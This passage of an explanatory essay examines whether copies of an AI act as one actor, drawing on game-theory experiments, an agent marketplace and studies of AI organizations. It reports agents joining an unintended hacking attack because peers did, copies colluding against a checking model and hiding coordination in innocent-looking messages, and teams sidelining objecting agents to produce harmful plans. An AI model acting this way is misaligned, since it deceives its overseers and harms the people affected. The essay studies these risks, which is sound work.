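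Perfect coordination also takes more than a common goal. Two friends who want to meet in Paris but haven't agreed where may wait at different stations. Copies have an advantage because each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. The prediction may fail if they have seen different things, so copies with separate memories would still need to communicate.

### What pulls copies apart

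Copies of an AI begin to differ as soon as they start work. A commenter on Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* listed nine degrees of sameness between AI systems, ranging from systems that are identical down to the last bit to systems with different architectures. In between are copies that have the same network, with or without some common memories. Two instances helping different customers usually have the same network but share no memory of their work. Much of what each tries to do comes from its instructions, and two customers may want opposite things.

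AI agents from the same family of models have already bargained against each other on a small scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and Claude agents then handled every negotiation for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* includes a cheerful message about "19 orbs of possibility finding their way to a fellow Claude", but the agents were working for different people. The stronger models got better prices, and the employees with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out. The agents were not all exact copies, since some were stronger than others.

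Training can also divide the members of a group. In the kind of collective Ngo describes, developers train each member separately, and members cooperate only because it fits their individual incentives. This can discourage teamwork even when everyone would benefit from it. Ngo gives the example of an agent that gets in the others' way when it starts to learn a new skill. The group's reward falls, so the agent learns to stop trying.

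Even AIs with different goals can be dangerous if they compete. Ngo compares them to human companies, whose competition makes people more dangerous to chimpanzees. Companies racing each other for timber can harm chimpanzees without having anything against them.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that today's AI instances "aren't all working in harmony", but add that companies run groups of agents in parallel when they want the best possible performance at any price. The current lack of coordination is weak evidence about the future, because most instances work for separate customers and nobody has asked them to work together. A developer could give a million instances the same instructions if it wanted them all to pursue one project.

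### Whether selfish copies would cooperate

Copies with rival goals may still cooperate if each expects the other to think as it does. Researchers often study this with the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's score in an example with invented numbers.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
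|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two selfish players will both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

If the players are exact copies in exactly the same situation, they will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each. Even a selfish copy might therefore cooperate. Philosophers who favor *evidential decision theory* accept this reasoning because a copy's choice is evidence of what the other will choose, while those who favor *causal decision theory* reject it because neither choice causes the other.

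Players who are similar but not identical have to estimate how likely they are to choose alike. Let *b* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and suppose that it otherwise defects. Cooperating then scores 3*b* on average and defecting scores 1, so a selfish player does better by cooperating if *b* is more than a third. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't make the same one, defecting scores *b* + 5(1 − *b*) on average, and cooperating scores higher only if *b* is more than five-sevenths, or about 71%. For values of *b* between a third and five-sevenths, a selfish player therefore does better by cooperating in the first case and defecting in the second.

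Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models on this game. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they gave a similarity level, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

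The other three models behaved differently. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even when its partner was supposedly 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. So a model may defect even when its partner is presented as a copy of it.

Even the models that cooperated did not seem to adopt a common goal. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons these models gave, and found that maximizing their own score was important throughout, while concern for the players' total score was mostly absent. The models cooperated because they thought it would raise their own scores, so they could stop if the payoffs changed or the players came to seem less alike.

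Cooperation based on similarity might also be easy to exploit. Gemini and Claude models responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so someone might get an agent to cooperate just by telling it that the other side was very similar to it. More capable models may be more willing to reason this way, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which greater capability correlated with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

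Larger groups make cooperation harder. Kundu and colleagues analyse agents that treat similarity as the chance that others will switch strategy when they do. They prove that each agent's score will fall short of the best result the group could reach by all playing the same strategy by at most

*R* × (1 − *b*<sup>*n* − 1</sup>)

Here *n* is the number of agents, and *R* is the difference between the best and worst scores an agent could get. For exact copies *b* is 1, so the shortfall is zero for any number of agents. If *b* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1% of *R* for two agents, but it could reach 63% for a hundred and nearly all of *R* for a thousand. These are worst cases, and some games have no shortfall. But the models had great difficulty cooperating on the basis of similarity in a game with more than two players.

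Exact copies are also less common than they might seem. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A million instances with a million different assignments have different instructions, so they are not exact copies.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied a 20-round game. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves.

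The effect depended on the instructions. If both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when told they were playing themselves. If both were instructed to maximize their own score, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more, according to the table of results, although one sentence in the text describes the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes interpreted repeated reminders of its opponent's name as a sign that the researchers wanted it to compete.

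In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them each round and no longer asked for reasons. In the same pairings, the differences shrank to about 0.6 points or less and were no longer all in the same direction. In both experiments, the researchers also deceived the models, which were actually playing a different model. The results are therefore better evidence that models react to being told about a copy than of how real copies would treat each other.

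### Copying the group and covering for it

Agents can also do the same thing without agreeing that it is a good idea. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that agents recognized that nobody had intended the attack, but continued anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

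If many agents reason like this, a group can do something that none of its members would have done alone. Each agent treats the others' behaviour as permission, even when those others are only following too. An outsider who saw the group attack the same target could easily conclude that it had a common purpose.

Groups can also split. In the simulated mathematics conference mentioned earlier, some agents copied a cheating trick while others organized a boycott. According to Genewein and colleagues, the researchers who ran the simulation think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or alert the people in charge. Genewein and colleagues add that such whistleblowers would need protection against collusion and against false beliefs that spread from agent to agent.

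Too much harmony between copies is undesirable because they might collude. Developers often use one model to check another's work. If both are copies and each gets a reward whenever the other approves its work, their situation is much like the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that their cooperation is bad for the developer. Reading their messages may not be enough to catch them. Motwani and colleagues, cited by Großmann, showed that agents can hide their coordination inside messages that look innocent.

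### When a team behaves worse than its members

A developer might hope that a team of well-behaved copies would behave at least as well as one copy, since they could catch each other's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to *AI organizations*, in which several agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. They used five models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

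In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that American federal agencies had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. The organizations had managers, specialists and interns that emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers asked the agent working alone to imagine a discussion between the members of a consultancy before writing its proposal.

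In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the researchers had arranged for false stories to attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

AI graders scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on its value to the client, and separately on how well it followed the principles in Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the programs and measured results such as the number of views and the share of false stories. "Alignment" in this study therefore means following a developer's published standard, and the researchers do not claim to measure whether the AI was ethical in every sense.

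With Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on adherence. On the consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the adherence scale, partly because some earned high marks by refusing the job or proposing something entirely different. When Shen and colleagues counted only proposals that engaged with the client's request, the gap was still 2.27 points, so the refusals and substitute proposals explain only about a fifth of the original gap.

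One imaginary client, a bank, wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinanced their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to help exploit them and suggested more responsible kinds of loan. It scored 7 for adherence and 2 for business value. An organization proposed to look for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, sell them loans with regular refinancing, and keep records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. It scored 2.5 for adherence and 5.5 for business value.

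Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main reasons for the difference. One is that when a manager divides a job into narrow pieces, an agent may overlook rules that apply to the whole. Agents that only had to search the web or project revenue did not consider how the plan would affect customers, while a single agent that saw the whole plan always considered the ethics.

In one run of the news task, one agent on a team wrote documentation that listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed to contain more misinformation. Neither agent had seen enough of the other's work to notice the contradiction. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent, and the team's list got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

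The other reason is that willing agents worked around reluctant ones. When an agent refused to take part or raised an ethical objection, its colleagues often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from those who had no objection. Other agents stayed involved but added warnings to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to be helpful, and the models are helpful to each other too.

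Human organizations have similar problems. An accountant may prepare the figures for a scheme without knowing what it involves, and a manager can leave a troublesome colleague out of the next meeting. Reviewers in the software teams did not solve the problem. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

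### How far the result extends

The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap in adherence almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the gap after Shen and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

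On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between the team and the single agent was just as large. Better training of individual models can therefore close the gap, but not reliably. Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, while the two GPT models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for adherence both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones could do better or worse.

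Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit would conflict with ethics. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it does not show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work, where the most profitable plan may be ethical.

The AI graders' scores may also be unreliable, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without telling them which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups scored the organizations lower, but the difference was smaller in the human ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how closely a second rater would have agreed.

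Within these limits, the study is good evidence that alignment in individual agents does not guarantee alignment in the organization they form. The single agents and the organizations used the same model, so training cannot explain why the organizations did worse. The difference came from how the researchers and the agents divided the work and passed on information. The researchers tried 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents and found that their structure had little effect on this difference.

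The study doesn't show that these organizations had goals of their own. The clients asked for profit, and the organizations failed to apply a restraint that a single agent would have applied. To show that an organization had the goal of exploiting poor borrowers, in List and Pettit's sense of group agency, researchers would need evidence that it kept pursuing that goal when circumstances changed, for example by finding another way to exploit borrowers after somebody blocked the first. The news team looks even less like an agent with a plan, because its documentation and its code served opposite aims.

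Großmann argues that well-aligned individuals can form a harmful group, and that a well-aligned group can still cause harm once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. He also points out that rare failures add up. If each of a thousand agents independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 37%. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they are more likely either all to keep the secret or to leak it together. This can make failures less frequent but much more severe.

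Großmann also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation an AI might meet, partly because of mathematical results on how hard it is to verify complex programs. These results concern the worst case, so large practical improvements are still possible, such as the one from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5.

### One collective or a market

Whether future AI systems will act as a single unit depends partly on how they organize themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe two possible societies of superintelligent AIs. In one, huge numbers of similar instances constantly share what they know and cooperate closely, somewhat like the Borg in *Star Trek*. In the other, very diverse specialists and generalists compete in something like a market and keep reorganizing themselves.

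The case for treating AI as one actor is strongest if its copies form a unified collective. An adviser could reasonably ask what the collective wanted, and a promise from one instance might bind all the others. A flaw in its goals would also be present in every instance, with no dissenting members to resist it. But Genewein and colleagues allow for several such collectives, which could be rivals. Constantly sharing knowledge would not be enough to unify a collective, because two traders can read the same news and still compete.

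A market of AI agents has no single actor to bargain with, and an agreement with one agent would not bind the rest. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level general ability might first appear in such a group. Each agent would have only some of the necessary skills, but together they could do what an AGI does. Testing the agents one at a time might reveal nothing alarming. The paper therefore proposes governing the transactions between agents as well as the agents themselves, using market rules, auditable records, and reputations that agents can lose.

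*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It needs some connection to the human economy to be useful, so its designers have to decide how much can pass between the two. They also have to put most of the safeguards in place beforehand, because agents may make thousands of decisions before a person can react to one. Like the rules governments set for companies, these rules are meant to make the result acceptable even though the participants have different aims.

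Both pictures could apply at once if copies of one model filled most of the roles in a market. The copies would represent competing customers, as the Claude agents did in Anthropic's office, but they would have the same blind spots. A regulator would have to treat them as many actors when working out whose interests they served, and as a single risk when considering hidden faults in the model.

The commenter who listed the degrees of sameness also suggested two ways to tell one AI from several. The first is to ask whether two groups of computers would both go on pursuing goals if all the cables between them were cut. This mainly tests whether each group can manage alone, since two halves of a closely unified collective might also pass. The second is to ask whether the situation makes sense as a game between the parts, for example because one acts at random to stop the other from predicting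 it. By the second test, a buyer's agent that hides its top price from a seller's agent is a separate actor, even if both are copies of the same model running on the same chip.
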